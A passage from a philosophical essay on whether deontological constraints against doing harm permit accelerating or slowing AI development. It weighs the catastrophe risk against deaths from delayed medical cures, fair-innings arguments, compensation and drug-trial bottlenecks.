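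For someone who only counts deaths, these effects cancel out. They don't under the doctrine, as MacAskill and Mogensen show with a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls the dice gains a dollar and will also either save a life or kill someone, depending on the result. People who accept the doctrine should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. But the trip to the supermarket is a similar gamble. The argument goes roughly as follows:

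1. Almost everything we do causes some deaths in the distant future and prevents others, and we have no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
2. The reasons against causing a death are stronger than the reasons for preventing one or against allowing one.
3. If we sit still, we merely allow the deaths that follow.
4. Therefore, we should do as little as possible.

Being active also does good, but MacAskill and Mogensen deny that it matters who does the good. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the other person have it.

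They think it is absurd to conclude that anyone should sit still until she starves, and that supporters of the doctrine can best avoid this conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. Few supporters would welcome such a duty, since part of the doctrine's appeal is that it leaves them free to live their own lives.

Unruh offers an easier solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She defends the view that if an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it. The woman driving to the supermarket has no reason to think that she is making any particular person in the distant future less safe. Any deaths she causes then count no more heavily than the deaths she would have allowed by staying at home, so she may make the trip. She does put pedestrians on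 her route at slightly greater risk, but she can foresee that and drive carefully.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticised a similar reply with an example of Kamm's. A town is considering buying an ambulance with an onboard AI. If someone is in the road and stopping would mean the deaths of a larger number of patients, the AI will make it impossible to stop. Each resident is as likely as any other to be a patient or the pedestrian, so the ambulance could make everyone safer, but it still seems wrong to use it. The example suggests that an act can be wrong even if it lowers everybody's overall risk.

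According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Kamm invented this ambulance in 1996 and sees important differences between it and real self-driving cars. The ambulance also differs from frontier AI, because it is working as its designers intended when it runs someone over, whereas an AI that killed people would have gone wrong or been misused. So the example may not count against Unruh's reply in the case of AI.

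### Foreseen risks from AI

Developing AI will change which people are born, and some of them will cause accidents that would not otherwise have happened. This is no reason to stop developing it, because opening a bakery or pausing AI would also have this effect. The danger of a catastrophe is different because AI companies can foresee it, and some of their leaders have described it in detail. If their work makes anyone less safe, Unruh's reply does not excuse them.

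A supporter of faster AI development could answer that AI will protect each person from disease more than it endangers him, so nobody's overall risk goes up. This may be true of a seventy-year-old with cancer. But the typical 25-year-old American man in Barnett's example has only about a 4% chance of dying before 45. If an AI system had a 5% chance of killing everyone during those twenty years, it would make him more likely to die before 45 even if it prevented every other cause of death. He might still expect to gain over his whole lifetime, since without better medicine he will almost certainly be dead by 100.

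The answer therefore depends partly on whether we measure his risk over twenty years or over a lifetime. But Unruh's condition concerns anyone's risk, so a company relying on it would have to show that its system did not make anyone less safe, including people who are young and healthy. Bostrom's basic model can't show this because it only calculates people's average gain.

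## Can forgone benefits be large enough to justify risking catastrophe?

A company needs a stronger justification to risk killing people than to let them die, but the benefits of AI might provide one. Saving millions of patients through faster AI development would be a better reason for taking risks than most people ever have. Anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing harm still has to decide how much good would be enough to justify the risk, and whether every kind of good counts.

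### Constraints that give way

Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent man. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and some of his followers would forbid the torture even here. Many people find this fanatical. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even if they would lead to the best outcome. Threshold deontologists try to avoid the fanaticism without simply counting lives. They think a constraint, such as the rule against torturing innocent people, gives way when obeying it would be disastrous enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a threshold deontologist forbids torturing the man to save two people but allows it to save a thousand.

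Some threshold deontologists set one fixed threshold for every constraint. Others let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

A fixed threshold works badly for AI. If saving a thousand lives is enough to suspend the rule against killing, then the millions of patients whom AI might cure would suspend it regardless of how many people AI might kill. If we then compare only the numbers of deaths, we are using Bostrom's single scale again. A threshold that rises with the number of people put at risk makes more sense here, because exposing eight billion people to a risk of death is a greater wrong than exposing one person to it.

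The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the freedom not to help people may have a threshold too. A company can normally keep its inventions to itself, but perhaps not when millions of people will die without them.

### How much harder to justify?

Suppose causing a death needs *k* times the justification of allowing one. Let *A* be the number of extra deaths we should expect AI to cause if a company goes ahead now instead of later, and let *B* be the number of people who would die during the delay because they had to wait for AI. If nothing else matters, the company may go ahead only if

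*B* > *k* × *A*

The reasons on each side are equally strong when *k* = *B*/*A*.

Suppose a slowdown would lead to 10 million deaths that faster AI would have prevented, but would lower the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.05 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, the lower risk means 4.1 million fewer expected deaths, so the break-even value of *k* is 10/4.1, or about 2.4. Someone should go ahead if they think killing takes less than 2.4 times as much justification as letting die, and wait if they think it takes more.

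| Fall in risk from the slowdown (percentage points) | Expected AI deaths avoided | Value of *k* above which the company should wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 820,000 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.1 million | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 41 million | 0.24 |

If the slowdown lowers the risk by half a point, waiting is better even if killing is no worse than letting die. If it doesn't lower the risk at all, no value of *k* could justify the slowdown.

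Familiar cases give only a rough idea of how large *k* is. Most people think it would be wrong for Foot's rescuers to drive over one man to save five, so *k* seems to be more than five. But that man is certain to die, and we are more lenient about risks. For example, we let ambulances speed without checking that they save more than five patients for each pedestrian they kill. If *k* is 5, the slowdown in the example has to lower the risk by about 0.024 percentage points to be worthwhile. If *k* is 100, a reduction of about 0.0012 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000, is enough.

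Multiplying *k* by expected deaths follows Seth Lazar's proposal for dealing with risk. Sergio Tenenbaum has argued against this kind of multiplication. Deontologists have only recently begun to work on risk.

Some philosophers would set *k* at 1 here because they think the constraint forbids only using people as a means. A surgeon who takes a man's organs needs his body to save the others, but an AI company doesn't need the people its system might kill, since the cures would work just as well if those people had never existed. However, the man trapped in front of the jeep isn't needed to save the five either. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to run him over needs a wider constraint, and a wider constraint will cover AI too.

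A government that only permits or forbids private work has to weigh the deaths that result from blocking AI's benefits against the deaths it would let AI cause. Suppose blocking a distant rescue is 1.5 times as hard to justify as declining to help. If the government would merely be allowing the deaths AI caused, a ban that led to 10 million deaths would have to prevent at least 15 million to be justified. But the government also has a duty to stop companies from wronging people. If it therefore gives deaths caused by AI five times the usual weight, as the company should when *k* is 5, the ban has to prevent only 3 million.

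### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics of threshold deontology ask why the threshold for torture should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. The same objection applies to *k*, since nobody can explain why killing should be exactly five times as hard to justify as letting die. The philosopher Larry Alexander has also noticed an odd consequence. If we are one life short of the threshold, it may be permissible to put one more person in danger, because we could then kill an innocent man and save everyone, including the newcomer. An AI company one patient short of the threshold could make its launch permissible by infecting somebody with a disease that the AI would cure.

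The usual reply is that a vague boundary can still be real. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. Cook, in a thesis defending moderate deontology, thinks we can locate thresholds without arbitrariness by appealing democratically to people's moral intuitions. That could work for ambulances, which people know well, but it is less promising for superintelligence because few people have settled intuitions about it.

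A related debate is about how much of some property, such as the capacity to feel, a being must have before it matters morally. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the appeal to vagueness and argues that crossing such a threshold makes a moderate rather than a radical difference. This seems the better answer for *k* as well. Near the break-even point, the reasons for going ahead and for waiting are almost equally strong, so putting the boundary in slightly the wrong place is a small mistake. The company that infected an extra patient would have done him a serious wrong and gained almost nothing by it.

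A threshold that rises with the wrong may lead to exactly the same verdicts as a theory described by the economist Amartya Sen, which judges acts by their consequences but gives extra weight to the harm an agent does herself. If so, critics say, threshold deontologists are only counting lives in an unusual way. But two theories can recommend the same acts and still disagree about who may complain. Suppose a company goes ahead because *B* is slightly larger than *k* × *A*. A deontologist can say that the people the company endangers still have a personal claim against it, for example to be told about the danger and to have a say in how the company reduces it.

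### Harming people to benefit them

So far we have compared deaths with other deaths. But people also expect AI to bring wealth, new products and discoveries, and it isn't obvious that these can justify risking someone's life at all.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin drew a relevant distinction in a 1999 article about "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which people sue over having been born. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to pull her out of danger. In a second case, a rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. He can't contact them, so he flies over and drops blocks of gold, each worth millions of dollars. He tries not to hit anyone, but one block breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall.

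Shiffrin thinks that the rescuer did nothing wrong but that the man with the gold has a legitimate complaint. She calls something a pure benefit if it is good for a person without removing or preventing any harm. She argues that we may harm someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm, but not to give him a pure benefit, even a large one.

One objection is that almost any benefit can be redescribed as preventing a harm, since being poorer than one might have been is a kind of loss. Shiffrin avoids this by defining harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, disability and death, whatever we compare them with, so not every missed gain is a harm. The islanders who received no gold were not in such a condition. Some cases, like having a dull job, are borderline, but having cancer is clearly different from having last year's phone.

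Another objection is that many people would happily accept a broken arm in return for five million dollars. They might, but the rich man has no way to ask them, and his good intentions don't entitle him to assume their answer. AI companies can contact the people they endanger, so they have less of an excuse than he does.

### Adding up small gains

Even if one person's new phone can't justify killing somebody, a billion phones might. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a well-known case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to go, and his injury won't get worse if he waits.

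Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. He compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer has lost anything comparable. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, joked that some Harvard philosophers might act now but doubted that most people would agree, which is a reason to be careful about appealing to what everybody thinks. But someone who would leave Jones there should consider whether she would also let him die if the audience were large enough. If every small gain adds to the total, some number of viewers would be enough to justify letting him die, even if each gained only relief from a brief itch.

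If we never added up claims, saving a million people would be no better than saving one. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends a middle position called limited aggregation, under which we add up claims only if each is large enough to be relevant to the claims on the other side. Many people facing paraplegia can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of football fans whose match is interrupted can outweigh Jones.

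Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a precise version. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
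4. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger ones for more.

Voorhoeve excludes weak claims on the grounds that nobody may save her own finger rather than a stranger's life. If she can't press that claim alone, a million people in her position can't press it together.

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma, since any version of it has strange results when we combine groups. Suppose fingers are relevant to legs and legs to lives, but fingers are not relevant to lives. We should save a million fingers rather than a thousand legs, and two lives rather than one. But if we make both choices at once, the fingers no longer count, because they compete with a life. We should then save one life and a thousand legs instead of two lives and a million fingers, even though we should save neither the one life nor the thousand legs when the choices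 are separate. Hart replies that this is neither fatal nor really a dilemma, and observes that all the main versions of limited aggregation depend on how a competing claim affects what a person may want for herself. From that point of view, it is less strange that a finger stops counting once someone's life is at stake.

The dispute matters for AI because faster development would bring both large and small gains. If Voorhoeve is right, a supporter of speed can't add small gains, such as cheaper holidays and better films, to the lives saved, because gains that small don't count against the deaths that AI might cause.

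The obvious objection is that we regularly accept deaths for the sake of convenience. People drive to the cinema, and some of them kill pedestrians on the way. Perhaps we should discount each person's claim by its probability, so that an evening out can be weighed against a one-in-a-billion chance of death. But this also has an absurd result. Suppose we can save a man's leg only by releasing a gas that will kill one person, picked at random from forty million. Each person's risk is tiny, so if we discount their claims, we should release the gas, although somebody is certain to die. Similarly, one dying patient's claim could outweigh a small risk of extinction for everybody else.

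Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to this, but the difficulty mostly concerns very small risks. A 1% chance of being killed is serious for anyone, and an evening at the cinema wouldn't be worth that risk even to the person who wanted to go.

### Medicine, poverty, consumption and knowledge

Medicine is the benefit most likely to justify a serious risk. A cure for cancer prevents deaths, so it is not a pure benefit in Shiffrin's sense, and the patients' claims are as strong as those of the people AI might kill. The formula with *k* applies to it directly. The same isn't true of minor medical improvements, such as a better treatment for hay fever, and it may not be true of very long lives. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He rejects it because old age seems unattractive to us mainly when it brings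 illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people of that age have a great deal to lose, but it doesn't show that letting one person live past 800 can make up for someone else dying in their twenties.

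Reducing poverty also prevents harm, because poor people go hungry and die of diseases that rich people survive. Voorhoeve's rule gives their claims extra strength because they are so badly off. Bostrom adds that people with hard lives could reasonably accept a higher risk of death for the chance of abundance, since they have less to lose. But the rescuer who breaks a woman's arm has to show that there was no gentler way to save her, and rich countries could already relieve much of the world's poverty with the money they have. Faster AI will also help the poor only if its owners or their governments share the gains. Poverty is therefore a weak justification for risking everyone's life unless those governments are already doing what they can to relieve it.

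Most **consumer growth** in rich countries is a pure benefit. People would be glad of bigger homes and more entertaining games, but they aren't in a bad condition without them. Their gains, like the football fans', are also too small to be relevant to a death. Growth can still matter indirectly, because hospitals depend on other industries, as Barnett showed with MRI scanners. In that case its value lies in the patients it saves, whom we have already counted under medicine.

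Scientific knowledge is harder to classify. Not knowing what dark matter is harms nobody, and hardly anyone could claim a right to find out. Someone could reply that great discoveries are valuable in themselves, whoever makes them, and that Scanlon's method of comparing individual complaints leaves this value out. Even so, a slowdown would only postpone most discoveries. Physicists could still learn what dark matter is ten years later, but a patient who dies waiting for a cure can't benefit from it. Extinction would also destroy much of the future value of science, unless AI systems continued it in a way that had value. Wealth is partly similar because the economy can grow later, although people who die in the meantime would miss that growth.

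### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily risk of death. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He could also wait in case a more skilful surgeon becomes available. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because a person who plays Russian roulette and survives gains nothing from it.

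He is right about that. Superintelligence might kill largely the same people it might cure, so building it is unlike taking one man's organs to save five others. It also passes a test that Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed when she changed her mind about the runaway tram. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that a bystander who wouldn't turn the tram onto himself may not turn it onto a stranger, just as he may not steal someone's wallet to give to charity. AI developers would face the same danger as everyone else. And because the operation is meant to prevent death, Shiffrin's objection to pure benefits doesn't apply. The analogy holds to this extent, at least for people who would receive the new treatments.

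But a heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery. Doctors may operate without his consent only if he is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and most people are able to decide. Häggström would accept the agreement of a worldwide majority, but a majority can't consent to surgery on a patient's behalf. Majorities do decide on public health measures, such as adding fluoride to drinking water, but we accept this partly because the risks are very small. The analogy still helps a person work out what risk she would accept, but it doesn't justify imposing that risk on her.

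The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy also has only several months to live, while the average person in his model has 40 years. No responsible surgeon would offer a healthy woman of thirty an operation with a 20% risk of death because her heart will probably fail when she is eighty. The surgeon would tell her to come back in a few decades, when the technique might be safer. For her, superintelligence is more like elective surgery that she could have later. The analogy now fits only people who are gravely ill or very old.

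Surgeons operate on one patient at a time, so they can learn from an operation that goes wrong. If a launch of superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to improve the method, or to have children and rebuild. Anyone who gives even slight weight to humanity's future should therefore think it worse for everyone to die together than for only some to die, even if they care about equality and see some advantage in no one being sacrificed for the survivors.

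As one reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out, every generation has faced death, the condition that the surgery would treat, so every generation could have used the same argument to justify gambling everything on a chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1800 had discovered a potion that would either make them all young or kill them all, and had left it alone. We could be glad they did, even though they all died. Bostrom could reply that they had much less reason to expect the potion to work, but even if the gamble had been a good one for them, they would have been risking our existence as well as their own lives.

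Given these differences, little of the surgery analogy still applies. A closer comparison would be a town where everyone has a disease that usually kills in old age. A doctor has invented a drug that may cure it or may poison people, and she can give it only by putting it into the reservoir. Some residents are dying and want her to hurry, while others are young and want her to keep testing. She has a much better reason to take the risk than the man with the gold, and if the danger were tiny she might be right to go ahead. But even if taking the drug would be a wise choice for a dying resident, that doesn't justify giving it to the whole town.

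## What is owed to people who would die during a delay

Suppose the doctor tests her drug for another ten years before she puts it into the reservoir. The delay only postpones the cure for the town, or for humanity, whose possible future is so long that ten years hardly matter. People who fall ill after the drug is released are as safe as if she had hurried. But residents who die during those ten years lose everything the drug would have given them.

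### How much risk people of different ages could accept

A person's chance of dying during a delay depends mainly on age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of people out of 100,000 who would reach each age if death rates stayed as they were in 2024. Of the 58,997 who reach 80, 25,811 reach 90, so about 56% die within ten years. The figure is 2.8% for 40-year-olds and 0.7% for newborns.

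These rates show how much danger from AI each of them could reasonably accept to avoid a ten-year delay. Suppose that a launch today has a probability x of killing everyone, while a launch in ten years would be perfectly safe. Let R be the number of years a person has left on average without AI, G the number of years that a successful launch would add, and d her chance of dying while she waits. Launching today gives her an expected (1 − x)(R + G) years, and waiting gives her R + (1 − d)G. These are equal when

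x = dG / (R + G)

| | Newborn | 40-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years left without AI (R) | 79 | 41 | 9.4 |
| Chance of dying within ten years (d) | 0.7% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Highest risk worth accepting if AI adds ten years | 0.08% | 0.5% | 29% |
| Highest risk worth accepting if AI adds many centuries | 0.7% | 2.8% | 56% |

In the last row, G is so large that x almost equals d. Someone who could live for many centuries only needs to compare her chance of dying in the launch with her chance of dying before it.

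Even 0.7% may be too high for the newborn, because she would still have about a 0.7% chance of dying within ten years at the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. Superintelligence would therefore make her no safer over the next decade.

A real delay would probably not remove all the risk. If the risk today is 20% and success would add many centuries of life, a ten-year wait benefits the newborn if it lowers the risk to 19.4%, and the 40-year-old if it lowers the risk to 17.7%. The 80-year-old would lose even if the wait removed the risk, because she has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today and only a 44% chance of living another ten years. No single launch date suits all three, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

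### Priority to the worst-off

Bostrom recognises this conflict. The old and the sick can't wait for better odds, so they, like people with hard lives, should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people would. He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If we give extra weight to the people who gain most from speed, the best delay is shorter.

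Poverty and an early death tend to go together, which strengthens the case for speed. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries also have younger populations, and younger people can wait longer. According to Bostrom, the gap therefore narrows considerably if we compare the average number of years that people now alive have left, but it doesn't close.

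It is less obvious whether an 80-year-old counts as badly off. She may die soon, but she has already had twice as much life as a 40-year-old. Bostrom discusses four ways of counting:

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | The old and the sick | Shorter |
| Few years already lived | The young | Pulls towards longer |
| A short life in total | Whoever would die youngest | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
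| Dying before about 70 (the "full cup") | Mainly the young | Significantly longer |

Bostrom rejects counting the years a person has already lived. Imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition, and a single dose of a therapy that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. If we count total years of life instead, their claims are equal.

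Whether today's old or today's young will have shorter total lives depends on how fast medicine improves without advanced AI. At the American death rates of 2024, the average newborn would live to 79 and the average 80-year-old to 89, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of earlier ages. Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep improving at its recent rate, in which case today's children in rich countries will live so much longer that people around 80 will have the shortest lives. That would require newborns to gain more than ten years compared with present death rates. If ordinary medical progress is slower than that, counting total years gives priority to the young and favours a longer wait.

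*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) also starts from prioritarianism but favours the young. It assumes that an older and a younger person have the same chance of surviving each year of life, so the older person, having already survived more of those years, can expect a longer life overall. Reducing the younger person's risk then counts for more, even if each would gain equally from a reduction in their own risk. The disagreement with Bostrom about the old therefore comes largely from different assumptions about medical progress.

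But people would gain very unequally from avoiding a delay. If AI adds many centuries to life, a safe launch today instead of in ten years raises an 80-year-old's chance of living to see it by 56 percentage points and a newborn's by less than one. The newborn's interests would need about 80 times the weight of the 80-year-old's for her gain to count as much.

### A fair innings

The philosopher John Harris, whom Adler and colleagues quote, used "innings", the cricket term for a player's turn to bat, to mean a reasonable length of life. In his view, everyone should have an equal chance to reach that age, and the years after it are a bonus, which society may cancel when others need help to reach it too. The economist Alan Williams took up the idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997), which describes the feeling that anyone who misses a normal span of health, such as seventy years,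 has been "cheated", while anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". Williams applied this to himself as well, and *One and done?* quotes his appeal for "self-restraint by us elderly".

Unlike a supporter of the full cup, someone who believes in a fair innings can agree that the years after seventy are very valuable and still think that younger people have a stronger claim to them. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become longer too, while the cup would stay the same size. Because a fair innings depends on how long people normally live, it is difficult to apply to AI. A woman who dies at 80 just before major cures arrive has had a full innings by her own generation's standards, but only a small part of one by the next generation's.

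If seventy years is the right measure of a fair lifespan, the young have a strong reply to the old. Most of the people who would die because of a delay have already lived that long, and would lose some of the extra years beyond it. A catastrophe would take about 9 years from the average 80-year-old and 79 from the average newborn, who has had almost none of her seventy. The young would lose the most if a launch failed, and they could also wait most easily.

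But people under seventy die during a delay too. At 2024 death rates, about 22% of Americans die before that age. Piper's figure of five million deaths a year among children under five is about a twelfth of all deaths worldwide. Anyone who believes in fair innings should care a great deal about the people in this group whom faster AI would save.

Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, thinks that people who compare the young with the old often treat two policies as one: giving children high priority and giving old people low priority. Someone who would save a child before a 70-year-old might accept only one of them. Davies argues that fairness can't justify putting the old last, because old people's lives have differed so much from one another. He was 34 when he wrote the article, and says that if he died that day, he would still have had a better life than some people aged 70 or older.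 Many old people have had few opportunities because of poverty, racism or other injustices. He sees a limited case for giving children priority, because people who die in childhood are always among the worst off.

If Davies is right, we should not treat the deaths of old people during a slowdown as a minor matter. We could still give extra weight to children, both those whom AI might kill and those who would die waiting for a cure.

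His distinction may also explain why the public seems divided. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, participants firmly rejected the fair-innings principle as arbitrary and unfair to older people. But in *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth*, a citizens' panel on drug funding overwhelmingly wanted to put children before adults. Both groups could think that children should have priority but that nobody should be put last. Official bodies also disagreed. According to *Systemising triage*, the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand would choose the younger of two patients with similar medical priority, while Spain's health ministry thought such a rule violated equal human dignity.

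### Victims without names

Nobody can name the people who would die because of a slowdown. This might weaken their claims to help, though it doesn't excuse whoever is responsible for their deaths. Suppose a mine has collapsed on one man. The owners can spend their money either on digging him out or on stronger supports, which would prevent two deaths over the coming year among the other thousand miners. Many people would choose to dig him out.

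One reason is that he will almost certainly die without help, while each of the others has only a 1 in 500 chance of being saved by the supports. If we compare people's complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does with Jones and the football fans, the trapped man has by far the strongest. It would also be hard to live or work in a place where people leave a man underground while they can hear him calling.

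On the other side, the two miners who die for lack of supports will lose as much as the trapped man would have lost, and their families will grieve as much. Before the collapse, when no miner knew what would happen to him, all of them would have had reason to prefer the supports. It also seems odd for a person's claim to depend on what other people know. If someone had correctly predicted the two deaths and sealed the names in an envelope, opening it would not make those men's lives more valuable.

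Prioritarians can take either side. Adler and colleagues distinguish an ex ante version, based on what each person can expect, from an ex post version, based on how people's lives turn out. On the ex ante version, saving one man from certain death counts for more than removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of a thousand similar men, while on the ex post version the two are equally good, because each can be expected to prevent one death.

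In the debate about AI, giving priority to identified people would mostly favour speed. A man just diagnosed with motor neurone disease is like the trapped miner, while the danger from AI is spread over eight billion people. But nobody knows whether faster AI would produce a cure in time for him. Most of the people who would die late in a ten-year delay aren't ill yet, so they have no better claim to priority than anyone else.

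A government that chooses a policy for ten years should probably count in full the deaths of people it can't yet identify, since each of them will be identifiable by the time they die. This applies to the people whom AI might kill as well as to those who would die during a delay.

### People who are not yet born

Like the drive to the supermarket, a slowdown would change who is born. After a few years, most newborns would probably be people who would not have existed if AI had developed faster.

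Suppose a girl dies at age two, in the eighth year of the slowdown, from a disease that faster AI would have cured. She can't complain that the slowdown made her life worse, because without it she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On the person-affecting view, her death doesn't count against the slowdown. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is a reason to doubt that the view is the whole truth. Her parents would still have a complaint, since they were alive before the slowdown began.

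None of this weakens the claims of people who are alive today. The 80-year-old and the 40-year-old exist whether AI develops quickly or slowly, so we can say what each stands to lose from a delay. Nobody can dismiss their claims by saying that they owe their existence to the slowdown.

Like the people who would die during a delay, the people a launch today might kill are already alive. A launch in ten years would also endanger more than a billion children born in the meantime, most of whom would not have existed without the delay. But those children would be alive by then and would have as strong a claim as anyone else not to be killed.

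### What a society could give in return

A government that takes a family's house to build a road normally has to pay for it, even if everyone agrees the road is a good idea. Many countries also compensate people injured by a recommended vaccine. Patients who die during a slowdown lose something less definite than a house, because they never had the cure. But if a state tries to protect everyone by blocking people who were willing to help these patients, it places far more of the burden on the sick than on the healthy, so it plausibly owes the sick something in return.

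Compensation can help a patient only while she is alive, and the closest substitute for what she loses is faster medical research by other means. Bostrom imagines a breakthrough against ageing that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. If the research achieved this, a fifty-year wait for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. A society that successfully funded such research would therefore remove much of the objection to its own slowdown. However, Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people all over the world. Governments could shorten part of that process through reforms like the ones Amodei recommends to drug agencies.

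Better access to existing treatments doesn't require any new discoveries. Pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria kill many children under five, and doctors already know how to prevent or treat them. If better access prevented a tenth of all deaths during a ten-year pause, it would save about 68 million of the 680 million people in Barnett's calculation. If we count only lives, this is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

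This has two difficulties as compensation. A retired teacher in Lyon who has Alzheimer's disease gains nothing from mosquito nets in Malawi, so her complaint remains even if the total number of deaths falls. And rich countries arguably owe poor ones these treatments anyway, in which case providing them meets an existing obligation and doesn't also compensate for the delay.

**Exemptions for medical AI** would cost less than either. The state could leave hospitals' existing tools alone, as Newton asks, and let medical researchers use the most capable models that have already passed safety tests. This would preserve little of the benefit if Barnett is right that most future cures depend on much more capable general models. But refusing an exemption that adds no serious danger would be hard to justify.

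The state could also let dying patients take more risks with experimental drugs. Unlike a dangerous AI, an untested drug endangers only the patient who takes it. Regulators would still have to protect desperate patients from fraud and make sure enough people joined proper trials.

Finally, the old and the sick need a say in how long the slowdown lasts. Bostrom describes how a delay could go on indefinitely if the people in charge were never very old or very ill. They would always prefer to wait, and by the time they grew old, younger people with the same preference would have replaced them. The worldwide majority whose consent Häggström wants could have a similar bias, because half the world's population is younger than about 30. If the law that imposes a slowdown has an expiry date, the body that decides whether to renew it should include people who speak for patients, because they would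 have strong reason to ask whether another year of waiting would still make AI much safer.

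## How many deaths would a slowdown cause?

A slowdown would cause the deaths only of people whom AI would have saved, and only if it delayed whatever would have saved them. Someone who dies in 2027 of a disease that nobody could have cured before 2035 would have died at any pace of AI development. A one-year slowdown would therefore cause fewer deaths than the roughly 62 million that occur each year. The number depends on how many people AI would eventually save each year, and on how much a slowdown would delay whatever would save them.

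### From a model to a treated patient

Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into three tasks: working out what drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. According to *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026), AI has made most of its visible progress on the second task. Chemists can test quickly and cheaply whether a molecule binds to a protein, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn from the results. But databases already list more than a million molecules with activity of this kind, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Koller says the new molecules often target the wrong proteins.

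Working out what drives a disease is harder to speed up, because the necessary data often don't exist. Proteins fold in much the same way in very different species, so AlphaFold could learn from decades of experiments on all of them. Findings about Alzheimer's disease in animals apply much less well to humans, and researchers can't freely experiment on living human brains. A more capable model might suggest better experiments, but researchers would still have to run them.

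A promising drug then goes through three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
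| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Only about 6% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases at these rates. AI can save some time by finding suitable patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators. It can't make a disease progress faster, so finding out whether a drug prevents deaths over three years still takes three years. Shaywitz and his co-authors calculate that AI would help most by raising the success rate around Phase 2. If it doubled that rate, each trial would take as long as before, but twice as many drugs would reach patients.

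After approval, companies have to manufacture the drug, and health services have to pay for it and give it to patients. AI could help plan production and transport, but it can't make a government buy the drug.

The harm from a slowdown depends partly on whether new drugs have to queue for trials. If every drug spends eight years in trials and review, with no queue, discovering one a year later means that patients get it a year later. The long trials postpone this loss without reducing it. But if AI has already produced more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a new one has to wait for a place, and discovering it a year later may make no difference to patients. The surge of drugs that Amodei expects would create such a queue unless governments expanded or reformed the system of trials and review.

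### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose AI would prevent one million deaths in 2035, two million in 2036 and three million in every later year. A slowdown in 2027 then delays all of this by one year:

| Deaths prevented (millions) | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 and each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the slowdown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| With the slowdown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
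| Extra deaths | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

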